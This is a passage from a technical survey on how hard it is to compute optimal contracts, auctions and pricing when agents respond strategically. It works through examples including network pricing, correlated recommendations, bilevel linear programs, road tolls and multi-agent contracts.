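where aᵢ is the buyer's own interest in the good, Gᵢⱼ is the strength of j's influence on i, and f is an increasing function that may level off, scaled so that its slope never exceeds 1. If 2bᵢ is larger than the total influence on buyer i, every list of prices has exactly one equilibrium. Cai and colleagues then show that each buyer buys a positive amount at the optimal prices, which matters because a buyer who buys nothing does so at many different prices and the equations cannot pick one. The substitution pᵢ = aᵢ + Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) − 2bᵢxᵢ turns the seller's problem into a maximisation over x alone. Under a similar condition that also counts the influence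 each buyer exerts on others, the objective is strongly concave, and simple gradient steps converge to the unique optimum at a geometric rate.

The result also lets the seller measure what knowing the network is worth. If f(x) = x and influence is symmetric, the best price is aᵢ/2 for every network, which gives the price of 1/2 in the two-buyer case. If f levels off, aᵢ/2 is always strictly worse than the optimum, but the loss can be small. In simulations by Cai and colleagues, the largest gain from using the network was about 1% on a star of ten buyers and 0.2% on a network of 100.

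The substitution requires that the principal has enough freedom to support any behaviour it picks, and that a zero slope proves a best response. A seller who must charge everyone the same price can no longer choose all the purchases separately, although in a fully symmetric game this leaves a search over a single number. The second requirement fails for the supplier from the first section, who has two efficient output levels. If we solve his zero-slope condition for the price and maximise over output, with no negative prices allowed, the calculated optimum is to pay nothing, get about 2.84 units and earn 5.68. But if the supplier must choose an output at a price of zero, he would make about 0.9 units, and the principal would earn less than 1.8.

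### Recommending actions in private

When agents randomise independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of their individual probabilities. Equilibrium constraints are awkward partly because they contain these products. The principal can avoid the products by acting as a coordinator. It draws a joint action a from a distribution μ that everyone knows, and tells each agent only his own part, aᵢ. If every agent wants to follow his recommendation when the others do, μ is a *correlated equilibrium*.

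Suppose the principal can also see what agents do and pay them for obeying. Write tᵢ(aᵢ) for the payment to agent i for following the recommendation aᵢ, multiplied by the probability that he receives it. He obeys if, for every alternative a′ᵢ,

**Σ over a₋ᵢ of μ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] + tᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ 0.**

The constraint is linear in the unknowns μ and t. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) prove in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* that one linear program finds the best distribution and payments for any number of agents, even when the principal also plays and commits to its own action. More elaborate messages or payments would not improve on this solution.

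Without recommendations, the agents are assumed to play the Nash equilibrium the principal prefers. Finding that equilibrium is NP-hard with only two agents who may randomise, even if the principal has a single action. With recommendations, the problem becomes a linear program that can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 30 workers who either work or shirk, the program has about a billion probabilities.

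Recommendations can also raise revenue when the principal cannot see actions at all. The project from the previous section succeeds with probability 0.2 if one worker works and 0.8 if both do, at a cost of 0.12 to each worker who works. The best fixed contract earned 0.48. Suppose instead that the firm tells both to work with probability 1 − λ, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose one worker, tells him to work and tells the other to shirk. If it told only one to work and the project succeeds, it pays him a prize. It pays nothing in any other case.

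A worker whom the firm tells to work does not know whether he is the only one. He is willing to work if the prize is 1.2 × (1 − λ/2)/λ, and the firm then earns 0.56 − 0.48λ:

| Chance λ of naming one worker | Prize, in multiples of the project's value | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.4 | 0.512 |
| 1% | 119.4 | 0.555 |
| 0.1% | 1,199 | 0.560 |

Under fixed shares, a worker who shirks still collects 20% of the value whenever his colleague succeeds alone, which is worth 0.04 to him. The firm therefore has to pay each of the two workers that much on top of compensating his effort. Under the new scheme, a lone worker who shirks makes the project fail and gets nothing, so the firm pays only for the effort. A slightly larger prize makes working worthwhile for anyone told to work, whatever the colleague does, which also removes the bad equilibrium.

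No contract earns exactly 0.56, because the firm would have to set λ to zero and would then never pay the prize. Cacciamani and colleagues prove that some problems have no optimal randomised contract for similar reasons, and that the gain over fixed contracts can be unlimited. This happens in a variant of the example where effort costs 0.2 and the two succeed together with probability 0.6. The firm then gives away the whole value under any fixed contract that gets anyone to work, but earns nearly 0.2 by using recommendations.

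The program multiplies the probability of each recommendation by the payment attached to it. Cacciamani and colleagues replace each product with a single new variable, which makes the program linear. On its own, this substitution would allow a positive product with a probability of zero, which corresponds to an infinite payment that the principal never makes. They rule this out by capping each product at a large constant times the probability, and obtain a contract whose revenue is within any chosen ε of the best possible, in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε).

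They also warn that some agents may be unwilling to take part in such a complicated mechanism. The worker at λ = 1% has to believe that a firm will pay 119 times what the project is worth, in an event that occurs twice in a thousand rounds. A practical version would add a payment cap to the linear program and accept the lower revenue.

*Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024) summarises a 1982 paper by Myerson in which agents have both private types and private actions. The principal asks for honest reports of types, then recommends actions, and no richer form of communication earns it more. With finitely many types and actions, its problem is a linear program. Reports also affect how hard the problem is to compute. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study a principal who attaches payments to actions without asking for types, and show that under standard complexity assumptions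 the problem is hard with a single agent who has private types. Cacciamani and colleagues let agents report types and let the contract randomise, and show that a near-optimal contract can then be computed in polynomial time.

### When honest reports cost revenue

The proof of the revelation principle assumes that an agent of type t could have played sᵢ(r), the equilibrium bid of type r. This may be false if his type limits which bids he can place. He may still be able to report type r in the direct mechanism, which then allows a deviation that the original mechanism ruled out.

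Ho and colleagues give an example with one buyer, whose value is uniform between 0 and 1. Only buyers with values below 2/3 can bid more than 1. The seller charges 1/3 for any bid above 1 and 2/3 for any positive bid up to 1. Buyers with values between 1/3 and 2/3 pay 1/3, those with higher values pay 2/3, and the seller earns 1/3 on average. The best truthful mechanism posts a price of 1/2 and earns 1/4. If the seller instead asked buyers for their values and charged the same prices, every buyer with a value above 2/3 would claim a lower one.

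Their two-bidder version uses the uniform values from the 5/12 example. The highest bid wins, and the price falls as the bid rises.

| Bidder's value | Highest bid he can place | Price if he wins |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | 2 | he stays out |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Each bidder who takes part bids in the highest range open to him, since that range has both the lowest price and the best chance of winning. With probability 0.36, at least one bidder has a value between 0.4 and 0.6, and the seller gets 0.4. The seller gets 0.6 with probability 0.28, 0.8 with probability 0.20, and nothing with probability 0.16. Revenue is therefore 0.144 + 0.168 + 0.160 = 0.472, compared with 0.417 for the best truthful auction.

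The example needs an unusual constraint, one that binds buyers with high values more tightly than buyers with low ones. In *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers*, Berzack, Oshman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) study constraints that bind high-value buyers no more tightly than low-value ones and put no fixed cap on spending. Examples include buyers who cannot bid above their value and buyers who refuse any risk of a loss. The revelation principle and Myerson's formulas do not hold for every auction with these buyers, but Myerson's auction still earns the most revenue. Berzack and colleagues needed a new proof of this because the usual one relies on those formulas. They also point out that several earlier analyses put a constraint such as a budget into the buyers' payoffs and still used the classical theory, which was not justified even where the results are right.

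The theorem does not cover fixed budgets. In some earlier models that the paper cites, the seller earns more if buyers cannot overstate their budgets, and it can enforce this by making them pay the full stated budget with a small probability. The result also depends on the seller's goal. With three buyers who refuse any risk of a loss, a seller who wants to maximise the buyers' total surplus can achieve 0.7, against 0.5 in the best classical auction. It does this by occasionally charging the winner his full bid, which deters buyers from bidding above their values.

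Another obstacle arises when the principal cannot choose the format. Advertising exchanges often run first-price auctions because they are simple and transparent, and the seller may control only the reserve price. The truthful equivalent of a first-price auction is a different auction, so knowing the best auction overall does not identify the best first-price one. In the uniform case with identical bidders, a first-price auction with a reserve of 0.5 still earns the optimal 5/12. Suppose instead that one bidder's value is uniform on [0, 4/3] and the other's on [0, 4/5]. Myerson's auction then gives the item to the stronger bidder only if his value exceeds the weaker one's by at least 4/15, and it earns 0.453. A seller restricted to a pay-your-bid format has to compute how the two bidders would respond to its rules, as Ho and colleagues do when they learn such an auction by gradient steps.

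### Problems that stay hard with one level

Removing the inner game may still leave a problem that is too large to solve. If a seller has 20 different items and a buyer independently values each at one of two amounts, 40 values and their probabilities describe the problem. But the buyer has about a million possible types, so the linear program has about a trillion honesty constraints.

The optimal mechanism for selling several items follows no simple pattern that would give a formula like Myerson's. *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design* (Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos, 2013) collects small examples with one buyer, whose value for a set of items is the sum of their individual values. If each of two items is worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, selling them separately earns 2 in expectation, while selling them only as a pair, at a price of 3, earns 2.25. If each is instead worth 0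 or 1 with equal probability, selling them separately earns 1, while selling them only as a pair earns at most 0.75.

The revenue-maximising mechanism may even include lotteries. Suppose a buyer values the first item at 1 or 2 and the second at 1 or 3. The seller should offer the buyer a choice between both items for 4 and a lottery ticket for 2.5 that gives the first item for certain and the second with probability 1/2.

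| Value of first item | Value of second item | Buyer takes | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | nothing | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | both | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | lottery ticket | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | both | 4 |

The seller earns 2.625 on average if indifferent buyers choose in its favour, whereas the best menu without a lottery earns 2.5. The lottery ticket brings in money from the third type of buyer and is just unattractive enough to the fourth that he still buys both items.

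Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding the optimal mechanism is *#P-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Counting solutions is believed to be much harder than finding one. The result holds even for one buyer whose values for the items are independent and each take one of two amounts, so the hardness does not depend on competition between agents or on unusual preferences.

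The hardness result also covers every auction format, truthful or not. The proof assumes only that the rules can be computed, and that the seller and buyer can carry them out, in polynomial time. Replacing truthful reports with an indirect auction would therefore not avoid the hardness. A seller can still aim for a guaranteed fraction of the optimal revenue, and the approximation algorithms the paper cites achieve a constant fraction in many multi-item settings.

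A seller can also limit the size of the menu. Let Φ(t, y) be the value of outcome y to a buyer of type t, and g(y) its price. The buyer's best payoff is the maximum of Φ(t, y) − g(y) over the menu, which can be found by comparing the entries. *Universal Representation of Generalized Convex Functions and their Gradients* (Nehzati, 2025) turns multi-item auction design into a single-level problem by searching over such menus. It replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation so that gradient methods can adjust outcomes and prices together. Finite menus can approximate any buyer payoff function that a mechanism can produce as closely as desired. But revenue may have several local maxima, and because of the hardness result the seller should not expect a fast method of this kind to always find the highest one.

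## Why bilevel problems are hard even without a game

The multi-item auctions of the previous section are hard partly because a short description can represent a million types of buyer. A bilevel problem can be hard with only one agent, even if the principal knows the agent's payoff exactly and every function is linear. Interaction between several agents adds further difficulties, which the next section covers. In this section, x is the principal's choice and y is the agent's response, as in most of the literature on general bilevel problems.

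### How a linear agent rules out compromises

Suppose the principal picks x between 0 and 1, and the agent then solves

**maximise y subject to y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x.**

The agent raises y until it meets the lower of the two limits, so his response is min(x, 1 − x). This is 0 at x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. A principal penalised by y therefore wants x to be exactly 0 or 1. A linear program can't express this restriction, but the agent's response enforces it. Buchheim (2023), in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*, describes this construction and notes that it turns any linear problem with yes-or-no variables into a linear bilevel problem.

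One such problem is *subset sum*, which asks whether some of the given items add up to exactly a target T. With items of sizes 3, 5 and 6, the principal chooses x₁, x₂ and x₃ between 0 and 1 such that 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ = T. The agent maximises y₁ + y₂ + y₃ subject to yᵢ ≤ xᵢ and yᵢ ≤ 1 − xᵢ for each item, and the principal wants to minimise the same sum.

| Target | A best choice for the principal | Agent's response | Penalty |
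|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 7 | (1, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.2, 0) | 0.2 |

Items 3, 5 and 6 can give totals of 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14, so the principal has to split at least one item to reach 7. The penalty is zero exactly when some selection adds up to the target. A polynomial-time algorithm for linear bilevel problems would therefore also solve subset sum, which is NP-hard, so linear bilevel problems are NP-hard too.

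Without the agent's maximisation, the principal could choose x = (1, 0.8, 0) and y = 0, which an ordinary linear program would find quickly. The agent matters because he wants the opposite of what the principal wants. Ketkov and Prokopyev (2025), in *A Note on the Complexity of Bilevel Linear Programs in Fixed Dimensions*, recall that the problem is strongly NP-hard even when the two objectives are exact opposites. *Strongly* means that it stays hard when all the numbers in the input are small. A reduction from subset sum would not prove this, because subset sum with small sizes can be solved by filling in a table of reachable totals, but reductions from other yes-or-no problems do. With opposite objectives, every best response gives the principal the same value, so the optimistic and pessimistic versions coincide and the hardness does not come from the choice of equilibrium.

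### Where the difficulty sits in the linear case

Jeroslow proved in 1985 that linear bilevel problems are NP-hard, and Ben-Ayed and Blair gave another proof in 1990. Practitioners had long translated these problems into integer programs, which suggests that they belong to NP, but Buchheim found no published proof of this and supplied one.

If the agent's linear problem has a solution, it has one at a corner of his feasible set, and the constraints that bind there determine the corner. The principal's choice x shifts the constraints but does not change the agent's objective. Once the right set of binding constraints is known, the remaining conditions on x and y are all linear, and a linear program can check them. The set is therefore a short proof of a "yes" answer. In the example, the set specifies which of the two limits binds for each item. If the second binds for items 1 and 2 and the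 first for item 3, the principal minimises (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) + x₃ and finds (1, 0.8, 0). Three items give eight such linear programs and n items give 2ⁿ, and all of the hardness lies in choosing among them.

The pessimistic version is also in NP, although its certificate has to specify more sets. *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (2026) gives a different proof that the optimistic version is in NP. It translates the bilevel problem into a linear program whose constraints must hold in every scenario, where the decision affects which scenarios are possible.

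By the same reasoning, the problem can be solved in polynomial time when either the number of agent variables or the number of agent constraints is fixed. For example, an agent with 3 variables and 100 constraints has at most 161,700 corners, and the principal can solve one linear program for each.

Larger problems are usually solved with a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear problems where some variables must be whole numbers. For each of the agent's constraints, a yes-or-no variable records whether the constraint binds or whether relaxing it would gain him nothing. This formulation needs a constant M that is at least as large as each constraint's slack and the value of relaxing it at the solution. If M is too small, the formulation can exclude true best responses, and the solver may report a wrong optimum without warning. Buchheim shows how to compute a safe M in polynomial time,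 but it can be very large. His basic bound for a system of ten equations with whole-number entries up to 10 is about 4 × 10¹⁶, while ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits.

Users therefore pick smaller values. Kleinert and colleagues proved that checking whether a given M is safe is *coNP-complete*. (A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check.) In *On Big-M Reformulations of Bilevel Linear Programs*, Ketkov and Prokopyev (2026) study how hard it is to check M after the solver has returned its answer.

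### Even a local optimum is hard to recognise

A principal might settle for a *local optimum*, a choice that no small change improves. In a linear program, every local optimum is also the best choice overall. Vicente, Savard and Júdice proved that even checking whether a given choice is a local optimum is NP-hard in a linear bilevel problem.

A variation on the subset-sum example shows how this can happen. The principal chooses a number t between 0 and 1, and numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃ between −t and t that satisfy 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ = 0. The agent picks the smallest yᵢ that satisfies yᵢ ≥ xᵢ and yᵢ ≥ −xᵢ, so yᵢ = |xᵢ|. The principal earns y₁ + y₂ + y₃ − 2.9t.

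If the principal sets everything to zero, it earns 0. To do better, it needs every xᵢ to be at or very near t or −t, which amounts to splitting the items into two groups of equal weight. Items weighing 3, 5 and 6 can't be split this way, because each group would have to weigh 7. In that case |x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃| is at most 2.6t, so every move away from zero loses at least 0.3t, and zero is a local optimum. If the third item weighs 8 instead, x = (t, t, −t) gives an equal split and earns 0.1t, however small t is, so zero is not a local optimum. With n items, checking whether this one point is a local optimum means deciding whether any of the 2ⁿ ways to assign items to the two groups gives equal weights.

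Finding a local optimum is no easier. *On the Complexity of Finding Locally Optimal Solutions in Bilevel Linear Optimization* proves that, for any constant c above zero, it is NP-hard to find a choice within distance cⁿ of any local optimum, where n is the number of variables. With c = 2 and 50 variables, that distance is about 10¹⁵.

### One number can hide many choices

Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, prove that the linear problem is NP-complete even when the principal chooses only one number. This holds even if all variables lie between 0 and 1, the principal has no constraints of its own, and its number appears in only one of the agent's constraints. Unless P = NP, the principal therefore cannot always find the best value efficiently by trying many.

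Their proof packs n yes-or-no answers into the base-3 digits of one number θ, with 2 for yes and 0 for no. For example, θ = 20/27 is 0.202 in base 3, which stands for yes, no, yes. The agent's linear program recovers the digits one at a time:

1. Start with u₁ = 20/27. It lies in the top third of the interval from 0 to 1, so the first answer is yes. The remainder is u₂ = 3u₁ − 2 = 2/9.
2. Since u₂ lies in the bottom third, the second answer is no, and u₃ = 3u₂ = 2/3.
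3. Since u₃ lies in the top third, whose lower end is 2/3, the third answer is yes.

A value strictly inside the middle third produces a fractional answer, which reduces the principal's payoff, as with min(x, 1 − x). The agent must settle the digits in order, and Sugishita and Carvalho ensure this with a single linear objective whose weights shrink quickly from one digit to the next. The agent's remaining variables evaluate a logical formula on the answers. The principal's optimal payoff is 1 if some set of answers makes the formula true, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of the optimum would tell these cases apart, so approximation is NP-hard as well.

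With 30 answers, there are about a billion combinations, and some of the corresponding values of θ are only about 10⁻¹⁴ apart. A plot of revenue against one parameter can therefore miss the optimum, even on a fine grid. A local optimum is easier to find here than in the general case, because the principal's best payoff is a continuous, piecewise linear function of θ. An algorithm can compute the slope and repeatedly halve the interval until it reaches a local optimum, in polynomial time. But deciding whether a given θ is the best overall is coNP-complete.

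Sugishita and Carvalho extend the result to a principal who sets one price, which affects a single coefficient of the agent's objective. In their construction, the principal's payoff depends on the agent's choice, not on his payment, so the proof does not directly cover a seller who cares only about revenue from that price.

### When the agent's own problem is hard

If the agent solves a linear program, we can compute his best response in polynomial time. If he has to choose whole numbers, computing even one best response can be NP-hard, and the complexity of the principal's problem rises from NP to Σ₂ᵖ.

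With the same three items, the principal now names a target and wins if the agent cannot select items that add up to it. If the principal may name 6 or 7, it names 7 and wins, because no selection adds up to 7. If it may name only 8 or 9, it loses, because 3 + 5 = 8 and 3 + 6 = 9. To prove that the principal can win, we must name a target and show that every selection misses it, which is the pattern that defines Σ₂ᵖ.

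Jeroslow proved in 1985 that bilevel problems with linear functions and yes-or-no variables are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning that they are in Σ₂ᵖ and at least as hard as every other problem there. The status of general whole numbers remained open for some forty years, until Sugishita and Carvalho (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*, proved the same for them. They also worked out what happens when one part of the problem has a fixed size:

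| Variables | No restriction | Fixed number of principal's variables | Fixed number of agent's variables | Fixed number of agent's constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
| 0 or 1 | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Any whole number | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve if it may call a solver for NP problems. A principal with ten yes-or-no decisions can try all 1,024 combinations and call an integer-programming solver to find the agent's response to each. Trying every combination does not work when the principal chooses a single unrestricted whole number, because its binary digits can encode any number of yes-or-no decisions. If the principal and the agent together have a fixed number of variables, the problem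 can be solved in polynomial time in every row.

The 2026 paper proves that pricing is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In its problem, a principal sets prices and an agent picks items to maximise his utility minus what he pays, and the result holds even if the prices do not affect which selections he can make. The problem is in NP if the agent's constraints have a structure that makes his integer problem easy, as when he chooses the shortest route through a network.

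Bilevel problems with polynomials are Σ₂ᵖ-hard because smooth functions can imitate whole numbers. Bolte and colleagues, whose result on jumps appeared in the first section, prove this for polynomials of degree five, with all of the agent's variables between 0 and 1. Their proof uses the target game and puts two penalties in the agent's payoff. The term (t(1 − t))² penalises any variable t strictly between 0 and 1, and the squared distance to the target penalises missing it. If the agent can hit the target with a selection of whole items, that is his best response.

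### Why a concave payoff does not cure this and a strongly concave one helps

The agent's problem is convex when he maximises a concave payoff over a convex set. His best response is then easy to compute, but it can still jump as the principal's choice changes. For example, a buyer can buy any amount y up to one unit at a price x per unit, and he values a full unit at 0.5. His payoff (0.5 − x)y is linear in y and therefore concave. He buys the full unit at any price below 0.5 and nothing at any price above it, so as the price rises, revenue climbs to 0.5 and then drops to 0. Bolte and colleagues prove that polynomial problems with a concave agent can reproduce any piecewise polynomial function as the principal's objective, with any number of jumps.

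They also give a general recipe for making an agent's problem convex without changing the outcome. Take the supplier from the first section, with price x and output y. Multiplied out, his payoff is

**(x + 23)y − 22y² + 8y³ − y⁴ − 9.**

We can make the agent's problem convex by treating y, y², y³ and y⁴ as four separate variables. The payoff is linear in them, and the agent chooses from the convex hull of the points (y, y², y³, y⁴). His response still jumps from near (1, 1, 1, 1) to near (3, 9, 27, 81) as the price passes 1. This construction does not extend the Σ₂ᵖ-hardness proof to concave agents, because the new feasible set may have no short description.

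A strongly concave payoff removes the jump. Suppose storing y units costs the buyer 0.05y². His payoff (0.5 − x)y − 0.05y² then has a single peak at every price x. He buys a full unit at prices up to 0.4, 5 − 10x units between 0.4 and 0.5, and nothing above that. Small price changes lead to small changes in demand, and the best price is 0.4. Where no constraint binds, setting the slope of his payoff to zero determines his response, so the principal can differentiate through it. The gradient methods described later depend on this.

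Strong concavity helps only if the principal's choice does not change the agent's feasible set. An agent with the strongly concave payoff −(y − 1)² still responds with min(x, 1 − x) if his constraints are y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x, so the subset-sum construction works unchanged. Even with a fixed feasible set, the principal's payoff may have many peaks. If the agent's payoff is −(y − x)², he copies x, and a principal whose payoff falls by y(1 − y) for each item again has to solve subset sum. The problem remains NP-hard, but it is now an ordinary smooth problem, so small steps at least give reliable information about nearby choices.

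### Setting tolls on a road network

*An approximation algorithm for Stackelberg network pricing* (Roch, Marcotte and Savard, 2018) studies a plain revenue problem with the same difficulty. A company sets tolls on the roads it owns, and a traveller then takes the cheapest route, counting tolls and ordinary travel costs. At least one route must be free of tolls, since otherwise the company could charge any amount. If routes tie, the traveller takes the one that earns the company most, which the company can ensure by lowering that route's tolls slightly.

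In one of their examples, four toll roads lie in a row between the start and the destination, with no travel cost along the way. Four free roads offer ways round them:

| Free road | Toll roads it bypasses | Travel cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 1 |
| D | all four | 10 |

To keep the traveller on all four toll roads, the company can charge at most 1 on road 1, at most 3 on roads 1 to 3 together, and at most 1 on roads 3 and 4 together. It can earn at most 4 this way.

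The company does better by setting prohibitive tolls on roads 3 and 4. The traveller then uses roads 1 and 2 and leaves by free road C. Free road B no longer helps him, because it leads to road 4. The company can charge 1 on road 1 and 8 on road 2, which brings the traveller's total cost to 10, the same as on free road D. It earns 9, even though roads 3 and 4 are unused.

For a given route, the company can easily find the best tolls by going along it and setting each toll as high as the free roads still allow, but choosing the route is hard. Roch and colleagues prove that the whole problem is strongly NP-hard by building networks in which the company reaches a certain revenue only if a logical formula can be made true.

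Their approximation algorithm starts from the route that would be cheapest without tolls. If the revenue falls short of an upper bound for that route, the algorithm builds two new routes from it by replacing some stretches with the free roads that kept the tolls low, and repeats the procedure on both. In the example, the first route earns 4, and later routes earn 7 and 9. With k toll roads, the algorithm guarantees revenue of at least the optimum divided by ½ log₂ k + 1, which is half the optimum for 4 toll roads, a third for 16 and a quarter for 64.

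The proof compares revenue with an upper bound: the cost of the cheapest toll-free route minus the cost of the cheapest route when all tolls are zero. Roch and colleagues construct networks where even the best tolls fall short of this bound by the full approximation factor, so a better guarantee would need a tighter bound. If the number of toll roads is fixed, the problem is solvable in polynomial time, unlike the one-price problem of Sugishita and Carvalho, where the agent's problem can be any linear program.

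### What hardness implies for a particular problem

NP-hardness applies to a whole class of problems, and individual instances can still be easy, such as subset sum with items 3, 5 and 6. But unless P = NP, any method for general bilevel problems must return poor answers on some inputs, take very long on some, or rely on an assumption that excludes the hard cases. Anyone judging such a method should look for that assumption, such as a small agent or a strongly concave payoff over a fixed set, and check whether it holds for their problem.

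The hardness proofs use contrived instances that encode a logical formula in the base-3 digits of a price list, which real price lists rarely do. But large bilevel problems are also difficult in practice. Clemente and Prokopyev (2025), in *On Local Search in Bilevel Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, call them notoriously hard to solve at scale and turn to local search, which improves a solution through small changes. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem can still be manageable at a useful size. For one such problem, in electricity pricing, a specialised method solves instances with hundreds of decision variables.

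The complexity class of a bilevel problem is a guide to which solution methods can work. An NP-complete problem can be translated in polynomial time into a single mixed-integer program and passed to a solver. For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, no such translation exists unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ, so exact methods typically solve the agent's problem repeatedly during the search.

For a particular instance, an upper bound on revenue often gives a tighter guarantee than the worst-case one. In the toll example, the upper bound is 10, so a company that has found tolls that raise 9 knows it has at least 90% of the optimum, whereas the general guarantee for four toll roads is only half.

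## How much harder the agents' game makes it

A contract problem with one agent becomes hard when the agent's constraints or whole-number choices encode a hard problem. With two agents, it can be hard even though each agent's best response is easy to compute. Suppose an agent can take on any subset of several tasks, and the principal pays him a share of the project's value. If the tasks reinforce each other, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best share. Ezra and colleagues prove that once a second agent works on the same project, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the principal any fixed fraction of the best revenue, unless P = NP.

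### What works with one agent

Feldman gives an example with three tasks that add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the chance of success and cost the agent 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The agent takes on a task once his share of what it adds covers its cost.

| Share | Tasks he takes on | Chance of success | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4/5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

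The principal only has to compare the three *critical shares*, at which the agent's response changes, because at any share between them she pays more for the same work. If the tasks interact, a simple search still finds the critical shares. It starts with two shares that produce different responses, computes the share at which the agent would be indifferent between those responses, and works out his best response there. If that response is new, the search repeats the step on both sides. This works because a higher share never lowers the chance of success.

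With several agents, a *critical contract* is the lowest list of shares that makes a given action profile an equilibrium. To use the same method, the principal needs a short list of critical contracts, a way to find them, and a way to pick its best equilibrium under each. Ezra and colleagues find a type of project for each of these needs in which it alone causes the hardness, with only two agents:

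| Type of project | Number of critical contracts | Finding them | Picking the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermodular | can grow faster than any polynomial | easy, if there are few | easy |
| Weighted matroid rank | polynomial | easy | hard |
| Some gross substitutes | polynomial | hard | easy |

### Too many candidate contracts

A project is *supermodular* if each action adds more when the agents are already taking more actions. The principal's best equilibrium under a given contract is then easy to find. Both agents start with all their actions, and each drops whatever is not worth its cost given what the other still does. Dropping an action only makes the remaining ones less worthwhile, so neither agent wants to resume a dropped action, and the process ends after at most as many rounds as there are actions. It ends at the equilibrium with the most actions, which is the best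 one for the principal.

The difficulty comes from the number of candidate contracts. If the principal raises one share and leaves the other alone, the best equilibrium can only grow, so with m actions it changes at most m times. Ezra and colleagues instead raise one share and lower the other by the same amount. In their projects, the number of critical contracts, at which the equilibrium changes, grows exponentially with √m.

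These contracts can encode subset sum. For each of the items 3, 5 and 6 from the previous section, agent 1 has an action that represents including the item, and agent 2 has one that represents leaving it out. As pay moves from agent 2 to agent 1, the equilibrium passes through all eight selections, using the same repeated splitting into thirds that encoded many answers in one number.

Two more actions test whether the selected items hit the target. Let d be the selected total minus the target. Agent 2's test action adds b + d to the project and agent 1's adds b − d, where b is a constant, and each costs c. Both agents take their test action only if their shares add up to at least

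**c/(b + d) + c/(b − d).**

With b = 20 and c = 9.99, this is 0.999 when d = 0 and at least 1.0015 when the selection misses the target, in which case the principal would have to pay out more than the project is worth. A successful test makes a very valuable pair of actions worthwhile. The project always fails without a final action, which costs more than an agent could earn if the test failed. The best revenue is therefore positive if some selection hits the target and zero otherwise, so an algorithm that guaranteed even a millionth of the optimum would solve subset sum.

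The theorem concerns the ratio to the optimum, but the principal may care more about the absolute loss. For a fixed number of agents and a project worth 1, an algorithm that tries shares on a fine grid gets within any ε of the best revenue in time polynomial in 1/ε. Ezra and colleagues also give an exact algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of critical contracts and does not need that number as input.

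### A short list of contracts, too many equilibria

In a *weighted matroid rank* project, only the most valuable compatible actions count. For example, each action might lay a cable of a given value in a network, where a cable that closes a loop adds nothing. Every critical share is then one of a few ratios between costs and values, such as one cable's cost divided by its value. Two agents with m actions have at most about m⁴ critical contracts, and the principal can list the candidates.

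But one contract can have a huge number of equilibria. Suppose two agents could each lay a cable between the same two sites. A second cable would be redundant, so there may be one equilibrium in which agent 1 lays the cable and another in which agent 2 does. Thirty such pairs of sites give about a billion combinations. Some may be better for the principal than others, because who laid the first cables affects which further cables each agent finds worthwhile.

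Ezra and colleagues use this to encode a colouring puzzle in which each item gets one of two colours and the goal is for as many of the listed triples as possible to contain both. The agent who lays an item's cable determines its colour, and every triple with both colours adds value to the network. Two expensive, isolated cables force every near-optimal contract to pay each agent about a quarter of the value. The principal therefore knows almost exactly what to pay, but still cannot get arbitrarily close to its best equilibrium in polynomial time unless P = NP.

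The proof shows that revenues differing by at most about 0.02% are hard to tell apart, so it rules out a PTAS but not an algorithm that guarantees 99% of the optimal revenue. If all cables have the same value, picking the best equilibrium is easy, and the whole problem is also easy for a small team.

### A good contract with no trace around it

*Gross substitutes* are actions for which raising the price of some never reduces demand for the others. Weighted matroid rank projects are a special case. For the general class, Ezra and colleagues construct two-agent projects with only about m critical contracts and let the principal ask for all the best equilibria of any contract. Any algorithm that reaches 98.4% of the optimum with probability at least 2/3 still needs a number of questions exponential in m.

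With one agent, a principal who pays slightly too much still gets the work. When two agents' actions can replace each other, paying agent 1 slightly more may lead him to take on an extra task that makes some of agent 2's work redundant, so agent 2 stops doing it. In the hard projects, the best equilibrium exists only at one exact contract, where an agent is indifferent, and evaluating nearby contracts does not help locate it. A grid search over the shares would almost certainly miss that contract.

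### What an algorithm can guarantee for each type of project

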